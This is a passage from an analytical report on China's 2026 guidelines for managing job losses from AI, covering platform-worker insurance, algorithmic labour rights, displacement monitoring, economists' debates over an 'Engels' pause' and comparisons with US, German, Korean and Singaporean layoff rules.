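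Task 14 also offers a wider pilot of occupational-injury cover for platform workers. Ordinary work-injury insurance had 305 million members at the end of 2025, but it requires an employer, and a food courier often doesn't legally have one. The pilot began in July 2022 with seven delivery, ride-hailing and freight platforms in seven provinces and municipalities, and the government extended it to ten more in July 2025. The platform pays a small amount for each order and the worker pays nothing. The cover runs from when a courier accepts an order until the delivery is complete, and pays for treatment, disability and death.

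The pilot had covered around 10 million people by the end of 2024. That is an achievement for a scheme without employers, and it shows that a platform can collect contributions on each order. The published results are mainly about enrolment and payments, so it is much harder to tell whether couriers have fewer accidents or get their money quickly. The General Office set no target for the expansion.

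Injury cover is useful to people who turn to delivery work after losing an office job, since the roads are dangerous, but it doesn't replace the income of a courier whose orders go to a robot. A platform that can insure each order could probably also detect a collapse in a courier's orders. The same system might therefore one day support a form of unemployment insurance, though there is no sign of that in task 14.

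Some couriers can get more protection by proving that they are employees. Employees get severance and compulsory insurance, including unemployment insurance. In December 2024 the Supreme People's Court published guiding cases on platform work. In one, a delivery rider had signed a contractor agreement, but the company controlled the work closely enough for the court to find an employment relationship. In two of the other cases, a live-streamer and a driver failed to prove that they were employees.

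### Rights for people who work under an algorithm

Task 13 mostly covers people who keep their jobs while AI changes the work. The General Office tells officials to press firms to respect existing rights to pay, rest and safety, and to improve consultation between workers and firms. It also calls for research into the rights people need when working alongside machines, so any new rights are some way off.

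China's Labour Contract Law already requires consultation. Under Article 4, an employer that changes its rules on pay, working hours, safety or work quotas must discuss the changes with its staff and negotiate them with the union or workers' representatives. This requirement should apply if, for example, a call centre let an AI system raise the daily target from 70 calls to 100. The employer still makes the final decision, and the discussion is worth little where the union is weak or staff don't know how the system sets the target.

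China protects the right to rest with a standard week of 40 hours and a cap on overtime, normally 36 hours a month. Employees worked an average of 48.3 hours a week in September, which is about 36 hours of overtime a month. Since the average is at the legal limit, a great many employees must be over it. Software that assigns tasks at all hours could make this problem worse, although AI didn't cause it.

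Task 13 also names several abuses of AI in personnel management. Yicai Global translated the clause as "cracking down", although the Chinese 依法治理 is closer to "dealing with under the law", and the law has gaps:

| Abuse | Main existing rule | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in hiring | The Employment Promotion Law bars discrimination by ethnicity, race, sex or religion and protects some other groups | Age is not on the list |
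| False job advertisements | Employers and recruitment sites must give truthful information | It is hard to prove that a real firm never meant to hire |
| Invasion of privacy | Under the Personal Information Protection Law, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them, and refuse one made by software alone | Applicants rarely know that software rejected them |
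| Loss of rest time | Rules in force since 2022 require platforms to improve how algorithms set orders, pay and hours | The rules contain no fine of their own for this |

Weak legal protection against age discrimination is the most serious gap for displaced workers. If a hiring model rejected the 45-year-old machinist because of her age, she would struggle to find a law that the rejection broke. The State Council's June plan aims to bring job discrimination under control, but neither that aim nor task 13 makes age discrimination unlawful.

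The clearest enforcement so far concerns delivery platforms. In November 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies began a three-month campaign against harmful algorithms, including ones that pushed couriers to ride too fast. Meituan, the largest food-delivery company, changed its app to remind couriers to rest after eight hours of work and log them out after 12. This is an improvement, and it came from officials pressuring a few large companies. But 12 hours is still a very long day, and a courier logged out of one app can open another. No Chinese court appears to have ruled yet on software that unlawfully rejected job applicants.

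### Do the firms that gain pay the workers who lose?

The first measures in task 15, whose title refers to an income-distribution system suited to AI, concern pay for people who already benefit from AI rather than a transfer of this kind. Officials are to guide firms towards pay systems that suit AI staff, and to improve incentives that reward highly qualified people for their knowledge. This may help Chinese companies keep good engineers, but it would also widen the income gap between those engineers and the customer-service agents their systems replace.

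Skilled workers get something closer to protection through guidance on minimum pay for different categories of skill. The word "reference" (参考) in its name indicates that a firm may pay less than the guidance, whereas the ordinary minimum wage is binding. A union could use the guidance in pay talks, but it doesn't help people without a job and does little for those whose skills AI has made less valuable.

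The General Office also wants to develop "innovative forms of work such as intelligent agents" (智能代理), but doesn't explain the phrase. It first appeared in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), in a sentence that also called for using them in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. There it most naturally meant software agents that do the work. In task 15 it appears beside helping workers "expand the boundaries of their abilities", so it now seems to mean people who use agents to do more. For example, a freelance accountant who serves ten small firms might be able to serve 30 with agents. She would earn more, but if total demand stayed the same, two other accountants with ten clients each would lose them.

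Finally, the guidelines encourage firms to put more money into AI services for the public good and into open-source communities. Free models can spread the gains from AI more widely. Li and Wang cite a model by Athey and Morton in which a powerful AI supplier takes much of the benefit through its fees, and good free alternatives should limit those fees. The savings would then go to the firms that use AI, and perhaps to their customers. Displaced workers would benefit only as customers or if they can use the tools to earn a living.

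Unemployment insurance pays people who lose their jobs, but most of the money doesn't come from the firms that replaced them. Suppose the company with 200 customer-service agents is in Chengdu, and each agent earns 6,000 yuan a month and has three years of contributions. The company and the agents together have paid in 432,000 yuan. If all 200 drew benefits for a full year, the fund would pay out about 5 million yuan. Insurance is meant to spread costs this way, but contributions depend on wages, so the company pays less once the agents have gone. The rest of the cost falls on employers that still have large payrolls, such as restaurants and clothing factories, and on their staff.

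Severance is the main payment a firm must make to workers it replaces with AI, and firms already owed it before the guidelines. Workers would also be paid during a buffer period if firms chose to fund one.

Liu Enzhi, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, told Yicai that social security has to give workers a stable income during the transition. The General Office comes closest to funding this in a line in task 14 about making good use of AI's "dividends" (红利) to protect jobs and improve livelihoods. It attached no tax, levy or fund to that line, so whoever earns the dividends keeps them unless a ministry or the legislature decides otherwise.

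## How will the government find out how many jobs AI creates and destroys?

The government plans to combine official records, a special survey of AI's effects on employment, and university research. It has not announced whom it will survey, when, or whether it will publish the results. By early December 2026, neither the survey nor any of the planned research centres appeared to have started. Even a good survey will miss some job losses, because many jobs disappear without a dismissal and employers often have reasons to misstate why they cut staff.

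### The survey, the models and the research centres

In task 16, the General Office tells departments to share data on the AI industry and on employment, and to build joint monitoring models for particular regions and industries so that they can detect risks to jobs earlier. The guidelines don't describe such a model, but one for call centres in Sichuan might track how many employees the centres insure each month, how many jobs they advertise and how much AI they use, then alert officials when staffing falls unusually fast.

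Several agencies hold the necessary data. The human resources ministry has the social-insurance records, and the statistics bureau runs the household survey. In July, the human resources ministry, the NDRC, the industry ministry and the National Data Administration called for faster work on assessing AI's effects, according to National Business Daily. The statistics bureau was not among them, although its survey is the main source of data on people without jobs.

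Task 17 covers the special survey, which is to track how widely firms use AI, which jobs it creates and replaces, and how demand for skills changes. The Chinese text also calls for an unspecified number of research centres on AI and employment, and for National Social Science Fund projects on AI's future effects on jobs and incomes.

The State Council had already asked for most of this in its five-year employment plan of June 2026. That plan called for a dedicated survey system on the same three subjects, according to China Policy's summary, *15th 5-year plan for employment priority strategy*. The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs a national priority* pointed out that the State Council had mostly told officials to "research" or "explore" such systems rather than build them. The October guidelines use a firmer verb, 开展 ("carry out"), but give no date for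 this work.

According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported that the authorities intended to use data on industrial electricity, social insurance and mobile payments. The plan mentions none of these. Social-insurance records would be the most useful of the three, because they connect a person to an employer. Electricity data could mislead officials, since a factory that replaces workers with robots may use more power.

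A few related projects have begun. On 21 November a national AI pilot base for the recruitment and staffing industry opened in Chongqing. It has finished five of 27 planned datasets and is the first in China to test ways of letting approved operators use public data on employment and social insurance, Xinhua reported. The base is meant to help recruiters use AI, not to measure displacement, although its data might help researchers later. Changzhou's human resources bureau said in June that it was exploring a system to assess effects on employment, according to The Paper.

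ShanghaiTech University's database of job advertisements is the closest thing to a working model for monitoring. It covers 1,267 occupations, and the team updates it every month. It could give officials an early sign that employers want fewer bookkeepers, for example, but it can't show whether bookkeepers lost their jobs or found other work.

### How 100 jobs can vanish without raising unemployment

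In a hypothetical city, 500 of the 10,000 people in the labour force are unemployed, a rate of 5.0%. Over a year, the city's offices bring in AI and cut 100 clerical jobs.

| What happens | Clerical jobs lost | How the household survey counts these people | Change in the number unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices dismiss 40 clerks, who become couriers | 40 | Employed | 0 |
| Offices dismiss 20 clerks, who stop looking for work | 20 | Outside the labour force | 0 |
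| 40 clerks retire and offices don't replace them; 40 graduates who would have got the jobs study for a master's degree | 40 | Outside the labour force | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **0** |

The city still has 500 unemployed people, but its labour force has shrunk by 60 to 9,940. Its unemployment rate is therefore 5.03%, which the statistics bureau would publish as 5.0%. If the 60 dismissed clerks and the 40 graduates had all looked for work and found none, the rate would have risen to 6.0%.

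The couriers who were already there may lose out too. If the number of orders didn't grow, 40 more people now share them, and a count of jobs would not show the fall in earnings.

Ban Xiaohui, a law professor at Wuhan University, wrote in Workers' Daily in July that there is a "blind spot" (监测盲区) in monitoring when employers cut jobs gradually by hiring less, letting contracts lapse and outsourcing work. As a result, national figures are slow to reflect the pressure on a particular industry, region or group of workers.

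Layoff reports won't supply the missing data, because employers only have to report cuts of at least 20 people or 10% of staff. If the 60 dismissed clerks worked in ten offices with 100 employees each, and each office dismissed six, no office would have to report the cuts.

Jobs that AI creates are no easier to count. The recruitment platform Maimai recorded a 789% rise in new AI-related job postings from January to July 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026). The percentage alone doesn't show how many postings there were, which could have risen from 1,000 to almost 9,000 or from 100,000 to almost 900,000. Some of the postings may also be for existing jobs with AI added to the description. Similarly, a survey that counted new job titles would include transfers such as JD.com's, which add an AI job but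 no employee.

### Why employers' explanations are unreliable

The simplest method would be to ask companies how many people they replaced with AI, but court rulings on AI dismissals give many of them good reason not to answer honestly. Ban notes that companies bringing in AI may describe dismissals as the abolition of a post, "organisational optimisation" or a major change in circumstances.

Other companies have reasons to exaggerate. A listed firm that is losing customers may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. A firm that wants an AI subsidy will want to appear to use AI heavily, and local officials with adoption targets are unlikely to question its claims.

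An honest manager may not know the answer either. Suppose a company has 100 clerks, its orders fall by 10%, and a new AI system cuts the time each order takes by 10%. It now needs 81 clerks. Either change alone would have removed ten jobs, so the manager could reasonably blame AI for nine or ten of the 19. But if orders had held up, the company might have kept all 100 clerks and found other work for those it no longer needed to process orders. In that case the clerks left when they did because orders fell, though AI may be why the company doesn't hire them back later.

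Official figures on AI use also vary widely. Xinhua reported in October that adoption across key industries had passed 80%, while other official figures were roughly 20–30%. These figures could all be correct, since they cover different firms and may define adoption differently. One company might count as an adopter because a few people in marketing use a chatbot, and another because AI answers most of its calls. Li and Wang put better measurement of actual adoption first among the tasks for future research. For its survey to be useful, the government would have to ask firms which tasks they give to AI and how much of each task AI does.

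### What linked records would add

Researchers could use linked records to estimate AI's effect on jobs without relying on companies' own explanations. They would survey firms on their use of AI, then match the answers to social-insurance records through each firm's registration number. That would show how many people each firm employed before and after it adopted AI, and their ages. Researchers could also track whether the people who left found other insured work, and at what wage.

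The next step is to compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms that didn't. If the adopters cut their clerical staff by 12% in a year and the others cut theirs by 7%, the difference of five percentage points would be a first estimate of AI's effect. An adopter that began with 200 clerks would have lost 24, about 10 of them because of AI and the other 14 because of weak demand and whatever else affected both groups.

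This method has its own errors. Fast-growing firms may be quicker to buy AI, which would hide some of the jobs it destroys. A firm that adopts AI may also take customers from a rival without it, whose staff then lose their jobs because of AI but are counted in the 7%. The comparison also leaves out any jobs created at the companies that supply the AI.

The records are also incomplete. Many workers have no unemployment insurance, and a clerk who becomes a courier may drop out of the data. The June plan calls for better statistics on flexible and platform workers, which would help if the platforms supplied data on orders and earnings. Insurance records may not show what job a person does, so firms would need to report occupations in the survey.

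Even with these faults, linked records would be far better than a count of layoffs that companies blame on AI. They could also help show whether firms that adopt generative AI hire fewer graduates. The guidelines call for departments to share data but don't mention giving outside researchers access.

### The mechanism against large-scale unemployment

In task 18, the General Office extends an existing mechanism against large-scale unemployment to cover job losses from AI. China's Employment Promotion Law already requires governments at county level and above to run an early-warning system for unemployment and to act when large numbers of people may lose their jobs. In June the State Council again pledged to prevent the risk of large-scale unemployment, Zhang and Woo reported for Reuters.

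Neither the guidelines nor the June plan defines "large-scale" or gives a figure that would trigger a response. The plan does list what officials should have ready:

- policies prepared in advance, and contingency plans;
- a local reserve fund for employment risks, in places that can afford one;
- unemployment insurance, to support people who lose their jobs, prevent layoffs and help people back to work;
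- a system for giving warnings about AI's risks to jobs and dealing with them.

The General Office adds that departments should jointly assess the risks and handle AI-related labour disputes, but it doesn't name the body that would call them together. The State Council's leading group on employment promotion and labour protection is the obvious candidate. In April the group approved an action plan for state-owned firms to raise the proportion of campus recruitment by more than five percentage points, according to Li (2026), in *China unveils action plan to stabilize employment, expand hiring*.

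A serious warning would probably lead to measures like that order to state firms. If 40 call centres in one city announced layoffs in the same month, officials could send job-centre staff, speed up benefit payments and ask state firms to hire. No measure on the public list would let them stop a company from using AI.

The mechanism works much better for a sudden wave of layoffs than for a slow fall in hiring. The invented city lost 100 office jobs while its unemployment rate stayed at 5.0%, below the June plan's 5.5% ceiling for the national annual average. The plan's other numerical goals, listed by China Policy, cover matters such as skills, education and insurance, and none of them measures jobs lost to AI. The State Council also dropped the five-year target for new urban jobs, which people outside government could check. Caixin Global puts that target at more than 55 million in the previous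 plan. If officials want a warning of job losses from AI, they will need an indicator that responds when employers post fewer vacancies or reduce their payrolls.

### Could anyone tell whether officials heeded a warning?

The best argument for monitoring is that nobody can forecast AI's effects on jobs with much confidence. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, written for the American debate, reports that some economists expect only modest effects in the near term, while others, along with several leading AI developers, warn of large ones within one to five years. So it makes sense to watch closely and act on early signs. If officials in Sichuan saw in March that call centres were losing 3% of their staff a month, they could have training courses ready by the summer, before most of the workers had left.

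A more sensitive system also gives more false alarms. Suppose officials monitor 100 local industries, and AI is causing serious job losses in five. If the system flags four of those five but also a tenth of the other 95, officials receive about 14 warnings, of which only four are right. They would need a second check, such as calling the firms, before spending money, and they would have an easy excuse for ignoring a correct warning.

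For that reason, the lack of published thresholds is a serious weakness. If a provincial model issued a warning and officials did nothing, they could say that the risk was too small, and outsiders would have no figure to check that claim against. A published rule might require new training places within 60 days whenever insured employment in an industry fell by 10% in a year. Workers and journalists could then see whether the province had followed it.

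The General Office did not promise to publish the survey, the models' warnings or the contingency plans. The Employment Promotion Law requires the government to publish the results of its labour surveys, but it is unclear whether that covers a special survey about AI. The statistics bureau suspended publication of the youth unemployment rate in 2023, which is a reason to doubt that the government will publish the results.

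Officials have some reasons for secrecy. News that an industry is in danger could scare off applicants and lenders, and local governments might adjust their figures to stay just below a known threshold. But Ban wants the authorities to issue warnings promptly so that companies, industry associations and job centres can respond together. They can't do that if only officials see the warnings. The government could warn the affected industry at once and publish the full data six months later. People could then check whether a warning in March had led to any new courses by September.

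## What do Chinese economists make of the strategy?

The economists quoted in Chinese media mostly support slowing job displacement while new jobs develop. They disagree about how serious the danger is, and few explain who should pay for the transition. Several of their arguments point to the same gap in the guidelines, which do much more to help firms use AI than to raise the household incomes that many new jobs would depend on.

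State media tend to quote supportive experts, so these views aren't a fair sample of the profession. Some of the best-known remarks also predate the guidelines. Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the most widely quoted of the group, spoke on 21 October at the Bund Summit, a finance conference in Shanghai, according to a transcript of the panel. Wei Qijia, a researcher at an NDRC information centre, spoke at a seminar on 22 October, the day before the guidelines came out. Yicai later printed Wei's words directly below the clause on the unemployment buffer period, so they look like a comment on it.

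Zhang Jie of Renmin University did discuss the guidelines themselves, as did editorials in Yicai and the 21st Century Business Herald, a business newspaper.

### Is China in an "Engels' pause"?

Much of the October debate was about "Engels' pause", a period in early industrial Britain when output per worker rose but wages barely did. It is named after Friedrich Engels, who described factory workers' poverty in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845). The economic historian Robert Allen popularised the term in a 2009 paper, which used other historians' estimates of output and wages.

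| | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| Britain, 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |
| China, 2014–2024 | about +75% | about +60% |

The British figures are Allen's, and historians still argue about them. Gregory Clark, for example, estimated that wages began to rise earlier. The Chinese figures combine official growth rates for output per worker with average pay at urban private firms, adjusted for consumer prices.

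By this measure, China was not in an Engels' pause. Pay grew more slowly than output, but it rose by more than half in ten years, whereas pay in early industrial Britain rose by 12% in sixty. The figures for 2024 are more worrying, with output per worker up 4.9% and real pay at private firms up about 1.5%. Ten years at those rates would raise output per worker by 61% and pay by 16%, which looks like Britain's experience. But weak demand probably explains most of the 2024 gap, since few Chinese firms were using generative AI seriously by then.

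Allen argues that the British pause ended because owners of capital reinvested their profits until capital was plentiful enough for wages to catch up. In this account, capital had been scarce and factories needed a lot of it, so its owners took a growing share of income. At the October seminar, Wang Song, a lecturer at the Communist Party's Central Party School, instead credited collective wage bargaining, new kinds of work, and the value that rich countries extracted from poorer ones through unequal trade.

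If Allen is right, investment could also end a pause in wage growth caused by AI, but only if the new capital needs workers. A new cotton mill needed hundreds, while another thousand AI agents may need very few. If Wang is right, workers need bargaining power, and China's only legal union federation gives them little. Wang recommended "harmonious labour relations", which is much vaguer. Mário Centeno, a former governor of Portugal's central bank, said at the Bund Summit that AI tends to isolate workers, which makes collective bargaining harder.

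Zhou Wen, a professor at Fudan University, uses the term much more loosely. In an article that Yicai quotes, Zhou warns of an Engels' pause in AI development that includes unequal benefits and an unbalanced job market, but also rivalry over technology and ethical risks. Among other things, Zhou wants laws on deepfakes, copyright and privacy, which may be good laws but would do little for wages.

### Cai Fang's case for acting early

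Cai accepts that national data, in China or any other country, do not yet show an employment shock from AI. But he sees early signs in hiring, such as fewer openings for new programmers, and thinks some employers are waiting to see what AI can do before they hire or fire anyone. Cai calls this a "brief quiet period" that the government can use to prepare, China Youth Daily reported.

His main reason for urgency is the "productivity J-curve", an idea from Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University and colleagues. When firms adopt a major new technology, they first have to reorganise and retrain, so productivity stalls or falls before it rises. Cai worries that firms will cut jobs during the dip, before AI has made the economy richer. Household incomes would then stagnate, people would buy less, and the productivity gains could come later.

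Ekkehard Ernst, chief macroeconomist at the International Labour Organization, gave an example of how the gains get lost. A software engineer may spend only a third of the day writing code. If AI halves that time, it saves a sixth of the day, minus the time spent checking the AI's work. An employer who expected a larger saving may still have stopped hiring.

Cai uses both the J-curve and the Engels' pause, but they describe different problems. During the Engels' pause, British industry produced large gains that workers didn't share. In the dip of a J-curve, there is not much to share yet, so a government that wanted to compensate displaced workers would have to borrow or find the money elsewhere.

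In a 10 November column, Cai roughly estimated job destruction by subtracting the net increase in urban employment from the number of new urban jobs the government reports each year. He found that job creation had been fairly stable for more than a decade while destruction had grown, and attributed this to industrial change and automation, including AI.

| Million people | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
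| New urban jobs reported | 12.1 | 12.4 | 12.6 |
| Net change in urban employment | −8.4 | +11.0 | +3.1 |
| "Destruction" by Cai's measure | 20.5 | 1.4 | 9.4 |

The official figures for these three years show that the measure is erratic. The pandemic explains much of the swing, and the measure also counts migrants who returned to their villages. It may reveal a long-term trend, but not how much of that trend is due to AI.

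The case for preparing early doesn't depend on this measure. Unemployment insurance for flexible workers, for instance, would take years to design, so waiting for proof of a shock would mean starting too late. Cai also argued in a November 2025 article that firms won't hold back on their own, because any firm that waits will fall behind its competitors.

### Are the fears overdone?

Su Jian, an economics professor at Peking University, argued at the seminar that technology promotes employment in the long run, as sewing machines and computers did, because lower costs create new demand and new industries. Cai doesn't deny this but, according to Yicai's report of his speech, says that old jobs disappear before new ones are created, a delay that history books tend to skip over. The delay matters because a 50-year-old who loses a job can't wait 20 years for a new industry.

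The Yicai editorial of 25 October goes further than Su, arguing that the panic over AI rests mainly on speculation and that AI will mostly make workers more productive. It gives the example of software, where it says engineers have not been replaced on a large scale and programmers were among the first to embrace AI. This is a fair point about people who already have jobs, but it is much weaker for newcomers, given the fall in advertisements for programmers and other exposed occupations.

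The best evidence for the optimists comes from abroad. Mark Pearson of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) told the Bund Summit about a survey of 8,000 employers in 14 countries, including the United States, Japan and several in Europe. Of the firms that used AI, 11% had reduced their staff, and 9% of those blamed AI, or about one AI-using firm in 100. However, the survey relies on employers' own explanations and can miss graduates who were never hired.

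In Beijing Daily on 3 November, Zhang Jie called the guidelines forward-looking and said there was no need to exaggerate anxiety about AI replacing people. But Zhang also said that the internet's main function was to connect people, while AI's is to replace them, and warned of a huge short-term shock to the labour market.

Zhang reconciles the two by relying on the Chinese state. In Zhang's view, the state can steer the pace of AI and its education system can train people for new work, while tourism and other services create jobs. This argument depends on the policy working. The guidelines give officials little power over private firms that automate with their own money, and Zhang did not estimate how many jobs the growing services could provide.

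### Should officials stop some kinds of displacement?

Wei Qijia wants officials to sort AI applications by type and regulate "unnecessary" displacement that brings no gain in social welfare. Wei also said rules should allow for firms at different stages of development, and that people should neither exaggerate the shock nor avoid the problem.

The idea has a respectable basis in economics. In an August 2026 column, Cai cites the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's distinction between the "right" AI, which makes workers more capable, and the "wrong" AI, which replaces them. Acemoglu has argued elsewhere that some automation is only slightly cheaper than the workers it displaces, so it destroys jobs without making society much richer.

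Suppose a customer-service agent costs 6,000 yuan a month and an AI system can do the same work for 5,500. Replacing her saves the company 500 yuan a month. But if her next job pays 5,000, and pay roughly reflects what she produces, society gains 5,000 yuan of work and spends 5,500 on AI, a net loss of 500 yuan a month. If the AI system costs only 500 yuan, society gains 4,500 yuan a month.

To apply this test, an official would need to know the price of the AI, the quality of its work and what the agent will do next. The price is also likely to fall, so a replacement that looked wasteful in January might be worthwhile by December. Wei's test therefore makes more sense for deciding what to subsidise than what to ban. The guidelines do not include such a test, although their employment-risk assessment could.

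Zhao Wen, a labour researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is more concerned with speed. At the same seminar, Zhao said that a transition that is too fast would sharpen conflicts over jobs and over who benefits, and called for a longer buffer. Zhao seems to have meant a slower transition across the economy, not the guidelines' notice period.

The 21st Century Business Herald reads the guidelines in much the same way. In its 27 October editorial, it describes them as controlling how fast AI spreads, with slower adoption where displacement is concentrated and faster adoption where replacing people brings the most benefit. It also says the aim is not to slow technology down. These claims are not quite consistent, because slower adoption in some industries slows the technology down.

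The guidelines may be cautious about the wrong industries. The clause on pace covers labour-intensive work, which brings to mind clothing factories, but Cai and Centeno both think AI is affecting more skilled jobs first. Cai fears that displaced professionals can only move to worse jobs. The Chinese job advertisements suggest a slightly different pattern, having fallen most for junior office work, but most of that work isn't in traditional labour-intensive industries either.

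### Would services absorb the workers?

Cai wants the government to develop industries where demand can grow a lot but productivity is low, and gives services as the main example. AI could take over much of the work in an insurance office, but a care worker who looks after five frail people can't easily look after 50, so if more people want care, employers have to hire more carers.

The difficulty is paying the carers. Suppose AI lets 80 people produce what 100 used to. The other 20 could become carers, and society would have as many goods as before plus the care. But the savings go first to the firm that cut its payroll, while the people who need care may have very little money. A pensioner on the residents' scheme gets about 260 yuan a month, which isn't enough to hire a carer.

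Cai seems to recognise this. According to Yicai, he wants pay and job creation in these industries to be "moderately decoupled" from each worker's productivity. That would probably mean public subsidies or public jobs, since private employers rarely pay people more than they bring in. The guidelines provide no money to help people buy such services.

A programmer who becomes a carer also makes the kind of downward move Cai fears, from a high-productivity job to a low-productivity one. This is still much better than unemployment, but whether many people accepted it would depend on care work paying well.

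### Who should pay for the transition?

Liu Enzhi of Tsinghua University wants social security to support workers through the transition. In Yicai's article, Liu describes social security as a safety net, a way to redistribute income and a shock absorber for the economy. It absorbs shocks because people who keep some income also keep spending, which protects other people's jobs. Liu does not say how large the benefits should be or who should fund them.

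Cai made a more detailed proposal in an October 2025 paper, which called for a shift from a "residual" welfare system, which helps people who can prove they are in need, to an "institutional" one that covers everybody. He thinks AI strengthens the case for this because the cause of a job loss is becoming harder to identify, and officials wouldn't have to identify it if everybody were covered.

To pay for this, Cai wants social spending to take a larger share of GDP, with more investment in people and less in physical assets. His principle is "distribute first, to help growth" (先分配，助增长). The government would improve welfare now and rely on productivity gains from AI to balance its budget across generations. That could work if the gains arrive, but by Cai's own J-curve they may come late, and the government would have to carry the debt until then.

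Others focus on the AI companies' gains. Zhao Wen said that these firms earn excess returns from public data and infrastructure, but that the rules on who owns those returns remain unclear. Ernst argued that a few companies are capturing the gains and that competition won't easily correct this. Among other reforms, he proposed a sovereign digital wealth fund, which could presumably pass some of the returns to the public.

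### The missing demand

Four months before the guidelines, Nie Riming, deputy director of the Shanghai Institute of Finance and Law, criticized the State Council's five-year employment plan. Nie called the plan's measures comprehensive but added that "employment is ultimately a growth issue" (Huang, 2026, *China unveils 'employment-first' plan*). Investment and retail sales had both fallen the month before. Nie also pointed out that about 70% of unemployed young people are university graduates, so a lack of education is not their main problem.

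The same objection applies to the October text, since training and job matching don't bring firms more customers. Michael Pettis, an American economist who has long worked in Beijing, has argued for years that Chinese households receive too small a share of national income to buy enough of what the country produces. He was writing about the economy in general, not the guidelines. AI could worsen this imbalance by raising output while holding down wages.

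Cai shares much of this concern. In a July 2026 column, he estimated that growth of 4.4–4.8% a year over the next five years would keep China on course for its 2035 goal of doubling GDP per person from the 2020 level. He thinks AI can support a new period of growth, but says it should not bring deflation or a mix of strong supply and weak demand. Cai did not present this as criticism of the government, but the guidelines do little to prevent either outcome.

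A defender of the guidelines could reasonably reply that one document on AI and jobs doesn't have to fix the whole economy, since the June plan already calls for macroeconomic policy to support employment and other policies deal with consumption. But the guidelines have their own section on income distribution, and the General Office put no money into it.

Even a modest transfer would be a start. About 180 million people draw the residents' pension, so an extra 100 yuan a month for each would cost 216 billion yuan a year, or roughly 0.15% of GDP. Many recipients are poor and would probably spend most of it. Some of that spending would go to the shops, clinics and care services where the government hopes displaced workers will find jobs, though the transfer wouldn't replace a displaced worker's wage.

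## How do other countries handle jobs lost to AI?

Other countries mostly apply their ordinary layoff rules when AI replaces workers. Germany gives employees the most say in how a firm brings in AI. US law gives workers little beyond a right to advance notice, which does not cover many layoffs, but a few states now ask employers whether AI was a cause. South Korea requires severance and consultation, while Singapore relies on subsidised training and voluntary standards. China is unusual in telling officials to assess how an AI project would affect jobs.

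The table gives the main rules in force in December 2026. Italics mark steps that employers are free to skip.

| | China | United States | Germany | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | 30 days for mass layoffs; *earlier warning about AI* | 60 days for large layoffs, 90 in New York | Four weeks to seven months, depending on service | 50 days to workers' representatives, 30 to each worker | As in the contract, or up to four weeks by default |
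| **Consultation** | Union or all staff, before mass layoffs | Only where there is a union | Works council, from the planning stage | Workers' representatives | *Union, where there is one* |
| **Review of AI projects for effects on jobs** | By officials, for some projects | None | None by the state | Of government policies only | None |
| **Reporting of layoffs** | Mass layoffs | Large layoffs, with a question about AI in some states | Mass layoffs, with reasons | Large layoffs | All layoffs at firms with ten or more staff |
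| **Retraining** | About 10 million subsidised places a year | Federal and state courses, which few job seekers get | Wage support for staff who retrain | Personal account of up to 5 million won | Credit of S$4,000 and a monthly allowance from age 40 |
| **Severance** | One month's wage per year of service | None under federal law | Usually negotiated | 30 days' wages per year of service | *Two weeks' to one month's wage per year* |
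| **Unemployment benefit** | Flat rate, up to 24 months | Usually up to 26 weeks | 60–67% of net pay, up to 12 months for most people | Almost flat, four to nine months | Up to S$6,000 over six months for lower earners |

### The American 60-day notice

The main federal law, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988, requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a large layoff, whether the cause is AI, a merger or a fall in sales. An employer that breaks the law can owe each worker up to 60 days' back pay and benefits, according to the legislative analysis *SB 951* (California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, 2026).

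Federal law requires notice of a layoff only if at least 500 people will lose their jobs at one site, or if at least 50 will and they make up at least a third of the staff there. A company can therefore cut 300 of 1,000 jobs at a site without giving notice. But if it shuts down a distinct operating unit, such as a whole claims department, it must give notice if at least 50 people will lose their jobs.

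New York has its own, stricter WARN Act. It requires 90 days' notice when 250 full-time staff lose their jobs, or 25 if they make up a third of the site's staff, according to *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025). Since March 2025, employers have also had to state on the notice form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and, if it did, name the technology.

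No employer ticked the AI box on New York's layoff notices in the first year or so, although more than 160 companies filed notices, according to the National Law Review. Yet American companies do publicly blame AI for job cuts. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 54,694 announced job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2025 and 142,393 in the same months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts. New York has about 6% of American jobs, so if it had a proportionate share of the 2025 cuts, employers there would have blamed AI for around 3,300 of them.

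Some of those 3,300 would have been in layoffs too small to need a notice, but zero is still hard to believe. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". A company that cut 300 jobs because of AI, weak sales and an office move could decide that AI didn't "contribute". Public announcements may also exaggerate AI's role.

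American employers have less legal reason than Chinese ones to hide the role of AI in dismissals. In almost every state, an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, so admitting that AI replaced a worker doesn't make the dismissal unlawful. Employers may still hide it to avoid bad publicity.

### California asks for more detail

California passed a more demanding disclosure law, SB 951, on 30 September 2026. Employers already had to give 60 days' notice when they laid off at least 50 people at a site with 75 or more workers. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), the notice must now begin with "This notice is for a technology displacement" if AI or other automation is a substantial cause of the layoffs. The employer must also state how many people it is laying off for that reason, their jobs, the functions the technology will take over and the type of system. The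 state will publish a summary every quarter.

SB 951 is not yet in force. It should take effect on 1 January 2027, California's usual start date, because the enacted text does not contain the July 2027 date that Giella gives. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), a law firm's note, confirms that the 60-day notice period, the thresholds and the penalties stay the same, so workers will get more information without getting it any earlier.

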